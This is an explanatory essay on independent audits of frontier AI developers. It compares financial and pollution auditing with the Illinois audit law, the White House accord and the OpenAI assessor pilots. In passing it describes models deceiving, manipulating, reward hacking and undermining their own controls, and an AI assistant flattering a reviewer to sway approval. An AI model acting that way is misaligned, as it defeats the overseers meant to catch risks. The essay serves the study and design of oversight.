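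When the AI system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the AI system, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive citations at random, so the questions with such citations may have been harder. Still, a safety report full of references could likewise sway a reader who doesn't open them.

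In a pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave up a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases (about 7%). Their estimates also moved towards the AI system's figures whether or not those were accurate. Time pressure made this worse, and more experienced participants relied on the AI system less.

Reviewers may also become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments they wrote fell by 22%. Approvals rose more with experience than with the calendar date, which suggests that the reviewers changed. But the study did not directly measure the code's quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.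 Less checking can also be reasonable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Claude Code let the agent act without approval more often, but also interrupted it more often.

People can learn which AI systems to trust if they find out when their own answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

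The first of these experiments used 123 undergraduates and deliberately hard questions, so experts might do better. But people who approve AI systems are mostly in the no-feedback condition, because if a safety report understates a risk, they may not find out for years, or ever. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. It is rare in written reports, but an AI assistant answering a reviewer's questions about a report could easily use it.

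A related problem is that auditors are less likely to act on warnings from software they didn't help to design. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment in which 173 audit practitioners saw an automated test flag a warning sign of fraud in a company's sales. Of those told to imagine they had developed the test, 54% said more work was needed and raised it with their boss or the company. Only 26% did so if they had inherited the test, or 34% if it came with a memo explaining how their predecessor had developed it.

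If the three groups were about the same size, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 54% and 26%, but it could easily explain the gap between 26% and 34%. A memo takes so little work that it is worth including anyway. For an AI safety test, letting the reviewer help design part of it would be better.

Auditors can also trust AI too little. In a survey cited by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), 88% of auditors believed that AI tools risk undermining professional judgment. The article attributes some of this resistance to auditors feeling that AI threatens their professional identity. Familiarity with AI may instead increase trust in it. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which finance managers whose companies used AI accepted an auditor's valuation more readily when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. Staff at an AI developer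 use AI constantly, so they may be more likely to trust it too much.

Replacing the human reviewer with an AI system doesn't remove the problem of misplaced trust. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could check an AI-written draft by looking up each line of a company's accounts, with nine lookups covering every line. When the reviewer was told that 3% of drafts contained an error, but 30% did, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true rate. Given the costs in its instructions, checking every line was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error, so it had acted sensibly on false information. Anyone who sets up an AI reviewer for safety evidence therefore shouldn't tell it the developer's own estimate of the error rate.

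### Reading a finished safety report

Some of these biases need a client or an employer, but others need only a report to read.

| Bias | What causes it | Would it affect a reviewer the developer doesn't pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A number or conclusion that the reviewer sees first | Yes |
| Leaning towards one side | Working for that side, even for a fixed fee | Less, if the reviewer works for someone neutral |
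| Convenient readings of vague rules | A reason to prefer one answer | Yes, if the reviewer wants future access or fears blame |
| Dropping a line of questioning | A boss who judges checks by what they find | Yes |
| Trusting AI output too much | Convincing output and no news of its mistakes | Yes |

Changing who pays the reviewer would therefore leave much of the problem in place. The order in which the reviewer sees the evidence also matters, and it is easier to change.

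Suppose a reviewer regrades 500 random transcripts from the developer's 10,000 test runs and finds six unclear cases. A reviewer who hasn't read the safety report might decide that four of them were unauthorised actions, a rate of 0.8%. But a reviewer who has read that the developer found 12 unauthorised actions in the 10,000 runs would expect about one in the sample. Four would seem too many, so the reviewer would be tempted to decide that most of the unclear cases were harmless.

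To avoid this, the reviewer could read the definitions and the test design, grade the transcripts, and write down an estimate of the results before opening them. They could also write down what result would make them refuse the release. After reading the report, they would have to explain any large difference between its figures and their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before seeing an AI system's recommendation reduced over-reliance. An approver without time to regrade transcripts could at least have a colleague remove the summary and the overall risk rating from the report, then read those last.

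Estimating first is unlikely to be enough for someone on the release team, since it didn't remove the effect of the role in the experiment with auditors. At least one reviewer should answer to someone who doesn't need the model to be released. That reviewer could also write the best case against release, so that the approver doesn't read only the developer's argument.

Reviewers also need a way to learn how often they are wrong. The developer could let an outsider plant errors in a practice copy of an old safety report, then show each reviewer what they missed. The errors should include subtle changes to definitions as well as wrong numbers. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who approve AI systems, but Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback would help. The exercise would also show an organisation which reviewers are good at the job.

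Finally, a developer has to decide how to treat an employee who delays a release for two days over a strange result that turns out to come from a broken test. If one delay in 20 reveals a real problem, finding it means accepting the other 19. The employee's manager should evaluate the decision to stop before anyone knows what the investigation found. It would also help if the manager's boss had already said that such delays are acceptable, because supervisors seem more willing to reward fruitless checks when they expect their own bosses' support.

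## Does it help to change who chooses, pays and inspects the auditor?

A company normally chooses and pays the firm that audits it, and can hire a different one the next year. Someone who works for one side tends to favour it even for a fixed fee, and an auditor who can lose the client has a further reason to be lenient. The best experiment on changing this arrangement involved pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Those who no longer depended on the factories they visited were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollutant was within the legal limit. The evidence from financial auditing is weaker, partly because the US reforms after Enron left the company paying its auditor.

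### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid only about $480 for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements despite these rules.

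The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 plants at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
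- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other 240 plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, engineers secretly repeated readings at some of those plants too. They found 59% of dust readings above the legal limit, while the auditors had reported 7%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

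Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings at these plants falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points. About three in ten plants filed no audit report each year, and adjusting for this reduces the fall to 19 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

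Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Limiting the influence of their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, since the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to honest reports only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

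### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't show for certain which parts of the package matter, because every treated plant got all of them. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and some probably work only in combination. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, a lenient auditor will still get more work. If the fee rises and nobody checks the readings, the auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the plant.

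Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the beginning, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the other three changes must have had some effect. Reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 of a standard deviation when the accuracy payments began. Re-checking may also have had an effect of its own, because auditors became more accurate at plants outside the scheme after engineers had recently checked one of their clients. But the last two results don't come from random assignment, so something else could explain them.

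Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that officials couldn't influence the choice. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since included random assignment in national rules, which also allow the government to bar auditors who falsify or conceal facts.

A financial audit would be harder to reform this way. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and get an answer most people would accept, but a second auditor would need a long time to learn a bank's books and might reasonably value its loans differently. For this reason, Duflo and her colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for more than a year at a time. They also note that reputation may discipline a few large audit firms better than it disciplined dozens of small ones in Gujarat, though the Enron case suggests that reputation can't be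 relied on.

### What the United States changed after Enron

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-204* (2002), the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, created the PCAOB and funds it through a levy on listed companies. Each company pays in proportion to its market value and can't withhold the money after an unwelcome inspection. Congress therefore gave the inspectors roughly the kind of funding that the Gujarat auditors got, but did not extend it to the auditors they inspect.

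The inspections seem to have made accounts more credible. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett took advantage of oversight starting at different times for different companies, and found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news after it started. This shows that investors trusted the figures more, but not whether the figures were more accurate. George Kramer, the former PCAOB lawyer, makes a stronger claim on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that pressure from inspections has substantially improved audits since the Act.

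Congress also took the choice of auditor away from executives. The directors on the audit committee now hire the auditor, set the fee and settle disagreements with management. They can't take consulting fees from the company, and they must give employees a way to raise accounting concerns anonymously. This is better than letting finance chiefs choose who checks their figures. But the directors also have reasons to want a clean opinion, and Enron already had an audit committee, led by a former accounting professor. Auditors interviewed for a 2010 study by Jeffrey Cohen and colleagues said that committees were more active than before the Act, but that management still had a lot of influence over the choice of auditor.

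### Consulting fees

The Act forbids auditors from selling bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial computer systems and several other services to the companies they audit. It still allows tax advice if the audit committee approves it in advance.

The statistical evidence for this ban is much less clear than the Enron case suggests, where Andersen earned more from its other work than from the audit. Mark DeFond and colleagues reported in 2002 that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to give struggling clients a going-concern warning. Richard Frankel and colleagues found in the same year that companies that paid their auditor higher consulting fees showed more signs of managing their earnings, but Hollis Ashbaugh and colleagues argued a year later that this result depended on how the researchers had set up the test. In 2004, William Kinney and colleagues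 found no clear link between restatements and fees for systems design or internal audit work, both of which Congress had banned. They also found that companies that bought more tax services from their auditor restated less often.

These studies don't show that auditors are independent of their clients. They mostly compare auditors who earn more from consulting with auditors who earn less, and both groups depend on the client for the audit fee. If that fee alone is enough to make an auditor lenient, the comparison will miss it. Even if Andersen had done no consulting for Enron, it would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose.

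The ban is easier to defend as a rule against auditors checking their own work. Andersen helped design the accounting for the Raptors and then had to decide whether that accounting was acceptable. A laboratory that builds a developer's safety tests and later reviews the results would have the same problem, even if it charged nothing for the tests.

### Changing the partner or the firm

Under the Act, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both step down after five years. The rotation is meant to bring in someone who will notice what the previous partner had stopped questioning.

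Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found little support for mandatory partner rotation. They used confidential PCAOB data on US audits from 2008 to 2014, covering 2,385 mandatory partner changes at clients of the six largest audit firms (figures from CPA Practice Advisor). On average, audit quality didn't decline the longer a partner stayed, and a new partner brought little visible benefit. Audit teams worked more hours after a change, but the increase faded. Some firms had the next partner "shadow" the old one beforehand, which makes the handover smoother but may also pass on the old partner's assumptions.

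The study can't show that the limit is useless. Nobody in the data could stay for 15 years, so the study provides little evidence about what long tenures would do. A partner may also be more careful if a colleague will soon read the file.

A stronger version would make the company change audit firms. Three former SEC chairmen supported this, but Congress only ordered a study of it. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2003 that forced changes might not be the most efficient remedy, given the extra cost and the loss of knowledge. The European Union has required such changes since 2016, generally after ten years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz found in an earlier version of their research, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), that changes of firm were more disruptive than mandatory changes of partner and more likely to affect quality. But US companies change firms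 by choice, sometimes because of a dispute, so these cases are a poor guide to forced changes.

Two cases already described suggest that making companies change auditors doesn't achieve much alone. Italy required this during the Parmalat fraud. Parmalat replaced Grant Thornton as its main auditor in 1999 but kept it on at subsidiaries such as Bonlat, which had the imaginary bank account. In Gujarat, plants had to change auditors after three years under the old system, but the next auditor also wanted to be hired, and 29% of readings were false.

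### What a signature puts at risk

An auditor who signs a bad opinion can be sued, fined or banned from auditing listed companies, and can lose other clients. These penalties can be severe, as Andersen's collapse and EY's two-year ban in Germany show, but they deter auditors only if there is a reasonable chance of being caught. Suppose a partner stands to gain $200,000 by keeping a client happy, and would lose $10 million in future earnings if a bad audit came to light. At a 1% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $100,000, so the partner still expects to gain by signing. If the chance were 20%, matching the share of readings that engineers repeated in Gujarat, the expected loss would be $2 million.

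Putting a partner's name on the opinion might make the risk feel more personal. Britain began requiring partners to sign in their own names for accounts from about 2009. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found in 2013 that audits then improved by several measures, including an increase in qualified opinions, and that fees went up. But the change came during a financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. In the United States, audit firms have had to name the partner on a public form since 2017. In 2019, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found little evidence that this had improved audits. A partner's superiors and the PCAOB already knew who had led each audit, so the people with power over the partner may have learned nothing new from the form.

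The Act also requires the chief executive and finance chief to certify that they have reviewed the accounts, that to their knowledge the report has no material falsehood or omission, and that they have told the auditor about any serious weakness in internal controls and any fraud by managers. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to 10 years in prison, and doing so willfully can bring up to 20. If misconduct leads to a restatement, both executives must repay bonuses and profits on company shares from the 12 months after the false accounts came out.

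It can be hard to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. Five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A penalty for knowing about a problem can also give executives a reason not to find out. The Act tries to prevent this by making them responsible for controls that bring important information to them. However, they have much less to fear from running weak controls than from telling a provable lie.

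### Who could pay an AI auditor?

Brundage and colleagues say that philanthropists and developers now pay for most outside reviews of frontier AI. They warn that reviews could become "rubber stamping" if reviewers compete for developers' contracts. Their alternatives include funding from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy, and businesses that use AI in risky settings. They see particular promise in insurers and regulators, but don't recommend any model yet because there is so little evidence. The comparison below adds direct government review to these options.

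| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It can start now | The reviewer may soften findings to keep the contract |
| A pool funded by a levy | A harsh report costs the reviewer nothing, if the developer can't choose the reviewer | Developers may lobby whoever runs the pool |
| An insurer | It loses money if it underestimates an insured risk | It has little reason to care about harm its policy doesn't cover |
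| The government | It doesn't need the developer's fees | Politicians can cut its budget or keep its findings secret |

Insurers would be well suited to paying for reviews of ordinary failures, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, but less suited to paying for reviews of catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $500 million, an accident that does $20 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $500 million. An insurer might also choose a lenient reviewer to keep a large customer.

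A pooled fund that developers pay into seems the most promising option, and it need not be expensive. If frontier developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, more than the £66 million in annual funding that Brundage and colleagues report for the UK's AI Security Institute. Someone other than the developer would have to assign the reviewers, because otherwise reviewers could still win work by being known as lenient.

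Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations can audit AI systems. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, and many specialise in one danger, such as biological weapons. If only two groups can test a model for deception, choosing between them at random adds little variety, though it would prevent a developer from dropping one after a bad report.

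Changing who pays also leaves reviewers dependent on the developer for access. A reviewer who takes no money may still soften a finding for fear that the developer will withhold its next model. Under India's new rules, auditors on government assignments have the right to enter a plant, take samples and see relevant documents. AI reviewers would need a similar right that the developer can't withdraw.

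Someone would also have to check the reviewers. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke a reviewer's accreditation. It could copy the engineers in Gujarat by regrading a random 20% of the transcripts a reviewer had graded. Basing the accuracy payments on agreement with a second reviewer would be risky, because both could make the same mistakes. Planted incidents would be a safer basis, since the right answer is known.

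An independent auditor can still miss important risks if the audit's scope is too narrow. For example, a reviewer who is allowed to examine only software tasks can't warn anyone about biological weapons. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

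### What an employee stakes by signing

Someone who approves a release from inside the developer has no clients to lose and, unlike an accountant, no professional licence. A bad approval could damage the person's reputation, but perhaps only years later and only if outsiders learn who signed. Refusing causes trouble straight away, because colleagues have to tell customers about the delay.

Owning company shares makes this worse. Suppose the approver holds $4 million in shares, and refusing to sign would cut their value by 5%, or $200,000. If approving carries a 2% chance of a disaster that halves the value, the expected loss is only $40,000. The approver therefore expects to lose less by signing, even though the harm to outsiders could be thousands of times greater.

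Harsh penalties for a wrong approval would be a poor solution, because a sensible person facing prison for an honest mistake would reject safe and useful systems or turn down the job. The executives' certificate is a better model because it punishes lying rather than bad luck. An approver could certify that they had read the full safety report, knew of no material falsehood or omission in it, and had told the outside reviewer about every serious weakness they knew of. The developer's chief executive should also sign, since otherwise the company could use the approver as a scapegoat.

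The approver also needs to be able to refuse without risking their job or pay. A committee of directors could hire the approver, set their salary and have the sole power to dismiss them, much as an audit committee does with an auditor. The approver's pay shouldn't include shares or a bonus that depends on the release. Executives who receive a release bonus could have to repay it if misconduct forces the company to correct its safety report. The Act's ban on retaliation against whistleblowers would also be worth copying, but with a wider scope. It protects employees who report suspected fraud and breaches of SEC rules, so it might not protect an engineer who reports a dangerous model whose risks the company has described accurately.

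## Which parts of financial auditing have AI laws and audit schemes adopted?

Illinois has adopted more of the financial audit than anyone else. From 2028, it will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and the lead auditor to sign the report. Six companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but their promise doesn't specify who the auditors should be or how much they may see. Neither scheme provides for anyone to inspect the auditors' work or sets out how safe a model must be.

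### The Illinois audit

The audit requirement in the law enacted by the Illinois General Assembly applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The legislature kept the audit clauses from the engrossed bill, an earlier version, without weakening them.

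A financial auditor would recognise most of the rules:

- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.
- The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.
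- It must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed.
- The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.
- The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

"Substantially complied" in the Illinois law is close to the financial auditor's "in all material respects". But the law doesn't specify how sure the auditor has to be, and it has no equivalent of a disclaimer, in which a financial auditor declines to give an opinion. Suppose a developer refuses to give an auditor the log of every test run, saying it isn't reasonably necessary. A financial auditor who couldn't carry out an important part of the audit would normally issue a disclaimer. An Illinois auditor should do the same, although the law seems to call for an opinion.

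The right of access also covers only materials, and the law doesn't mention interviewing staff or running the model. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for protecting model weights from theft. But PCAOB inspectors can judge a financial audit only because the auditor's file contains the evidence. If an Illinois auditor can't keep copies, it will be hard for anyone to check later whether the evidence supported what the auditor signed.

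The audit may also miss unreported incidents. Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the act, but the act limits it to Section 10, which deals mainly with the framework and the developer's publications. Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 72 hours. The framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor should examine that process. But the act doesn't require the auditor to check that the developer reported every incident, which would be a useful test of completeness.

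The auditor will judge the developer largely against the promises in the developer's own framework, and doesn't have to consider whether they are strict enough. A promise of "adequate" safeguards would be much harder to break than a numerical limit, and the law fines developers that break their own frameworks, so they have a reason to promise less. However, developers must cover ten topics in the framework and publish it, so outsiders can at least criticise a vague one.

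A yearly audit will also come too late for most release decisions. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, but the auditor might not look at the assessments until months afterwards. The audit could still improve later decisions, because staff would know that an auditor was going to check them.

### Which auditing standards are "generally accepted"?

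The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the US, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the rules for auditing financial accounts. Much of their content would work for AI, including the duties to plan the audit, stay independent, collect enough evidence and keep a questioning mind. But financial standards don't cover how to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities, or how to judge when a safeguard is good enough.

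NTIA pointed out that independent evaluations presented as audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor, but Illinois provides few criteria for either. It requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired a few such experts might qualify, as might a research group with no auditing experience.

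These firms would probably do very different audits. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither background is enough for every part of the job. Desai's firm would benefit from a rule that brings in assurance professionals, but the argument is sound. For example, a machine learning researcher could test a model thoroughly without checking whether it was the one the developer planned to release.

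Two new standards may help, though neither seems designed to assess whether a frontier developer's catastrophic risk is acceptably low. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which covers the conditions under which evaluators work. Desai also describes a joint product from the AICPA and AIUC that combines SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's controls, with a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting.

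There is still some time to write better standards. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the field had about a year and a half between the law's passage and the 2028 start to build the necessary expertise. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then. If nobody writes a standard, the first few auditors will decide what the phrase means while being paid by the developers they are judging. American accountants also wrote their own auditing standards for decades, until Congress gave the job to the PCAOB after Enron.

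### Four layers at the White House

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its wording. Each company is supposed to have four layers of controls and audits:

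1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They should also ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
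4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone in the first three layers, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

Large listed companies already organise the checks on their accounts this way, with management controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The accord goes further than the Illinois law by explicitly covering monitoring during training and by giving the auditor a committee of directors to report to.

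However, the accord creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Until then, a company that ignores its auditor could be embarrassed but would not be fined.

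Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design its controls and let it review only two of them, another could give an unconnected team access to everything, and both could claim to have kept the promise. The words "or evaluator" add to the problem, because someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities isn't necessarily checking whether the company's controls work.

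The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the deadlines that the six companies then agreed with a White House task force. (The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.)

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
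| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Under these dates, companies could hire their auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors are supposed to check. An auditor hired early might help improve the standards, but would then be partly reviewing their own work, as Andersen did at Enron. The companies also set no date for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and keep its promise without ever receiving a report.

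In September, the second layer was a team that checks whether the controls work. The first deadline instead describes a team that "monitors model safety", which sounds more like part of the first layer. If a company counts its existing safety staff as this team, nobody inside the company has to check their work.

The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, and similar incident reporting. The accord would have trouble qualifying because it is voluntary and doesn't define who the auditors are.

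### Who has been hired so far

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for outside safety evaluations ten days before the accord (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). Large consulting firms have many people who can examine a company's procedures, but they also earn money by helping clients use AI, so they may want to stay on good terms with developers regardless of the fee for the review. The Illinois ban on a "financial interest" might not cover this kind of ordinary business relationship, because the law doesn't define the term.

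OpenAI chose four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as "embedded assessors" who will work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX don't appear to have named their auditors by early December.

Transluce has published the terms of its assessment with OpenAI, so they can be compared closely with those of a financial audit. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will try to find out how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning, many transcripts and documents from OpenAI's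 safety cases.

Some of the terms are stricter than a financial auditor's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted findings. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers of an ordinary audit opinion learn about a refusal only if it was serious enough to change the opinion.

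Other terms would worry a financial auditor. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. It sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal model but catch it in the models already on sale, the public report could include only the second result, though the board committee would get both.

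Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer, narrower project in which six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will examine whether training encourages such behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

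In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo's research chief, Alex Meinke, later complained that OpenAI had limited Apollo's work to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak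 to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The list of approved employees is the most worrying restriction. Financial auditors need unrestricted access to staff because the person with something awkward to report is often someone management wouldn't choose. An engineer who knows about 400 deleted test runs is unlikely to contact an assessor if the assessor has to tell the company.

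*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also published the areas it wants outside assessors to examine and principles for how they should work, including time to fix problems before findings are published. Allowing this time is reasonable, because publishing an unfixed security hole would help attackers, and financial auditors also let management correct the accounts before publication. Correcting the accounts removes the error, but after a model is fixed, it is still true that the developer's tests missed the problem, and the assessor should publish that.

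The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he finds it plausible that OpenAI has met its commitments under the accord, as it claims, but argues that it hasn't kept Altman's stronger promise. That seems fair, because although the pilots have valuable, competent reviewers who can complain publicly about the pilots' limits, OpenAI still controls what they can examine.

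### A reviewer who disagrees in public

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, described earlier, are examples of finished outside reviews. In one, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

A financial auditor would probably have settled that objection in private. Management would have changed the text or persuaded the auditor, and readers would have seen a one-page opinion. METR instead published its reasons, so readers could judge the disagreement. Its reviews are therefore more useful to an expert than a standard opinion, but harder to use for someone who only wants to know whether the report is reliable.

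Publishing the reasons also lets other people act on them. According to NPR, a report METR published in November 2026 on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development prompted calls for new regulation. But METR had no legal right to the evidence behind any of these reviews, and a developer that disliked the results could invite a different reviewer next time.

### Checking from the inside

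Internal auditors are employees who test a company's controls but don't run them. In a well-organised company they report to the board, so that the managers they examine can't suppress their findings. The accord's second and fourth layers together come close to this arrangement, if the team in the second layer is separate from the people who build and test the models.

An internal team could do some things that an outside auditor can't do well. Each week, it could compare the log of launched test runs with the table of results and ask about any missing results while people still remember what happened. It could also open confidential files without long negotiations over security. An outside auditor who comes once a year could then test a sample of the team's work instead of starting from nothing.

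The Illinois law doesn't require an internal audit team, but some of its rules create work that one could do. The framework must explain how the developer ensures that staff follow it, and the outside auditor must assess whether senior people have the power to enforce it. Developers must also let safety staff report dangers anonymously, send them monthly updates on any investigation, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. An internal auditor would be a good person to run this reporting channel.

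Internal auditors still depend on the company for their salaries and careers. NTIA notes that organisations may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves, but it also warns that pressure to publish internal evaluations may make people less willing to examine themselves rigorously. A sensible compromise would be to keep the internal team's detailed findings private but give all of them to the board committee and the outside auditor.

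### Four levels of assurance

These reviews differ in depth, but a developer could call any of them an independent audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much an audit was able to establish.

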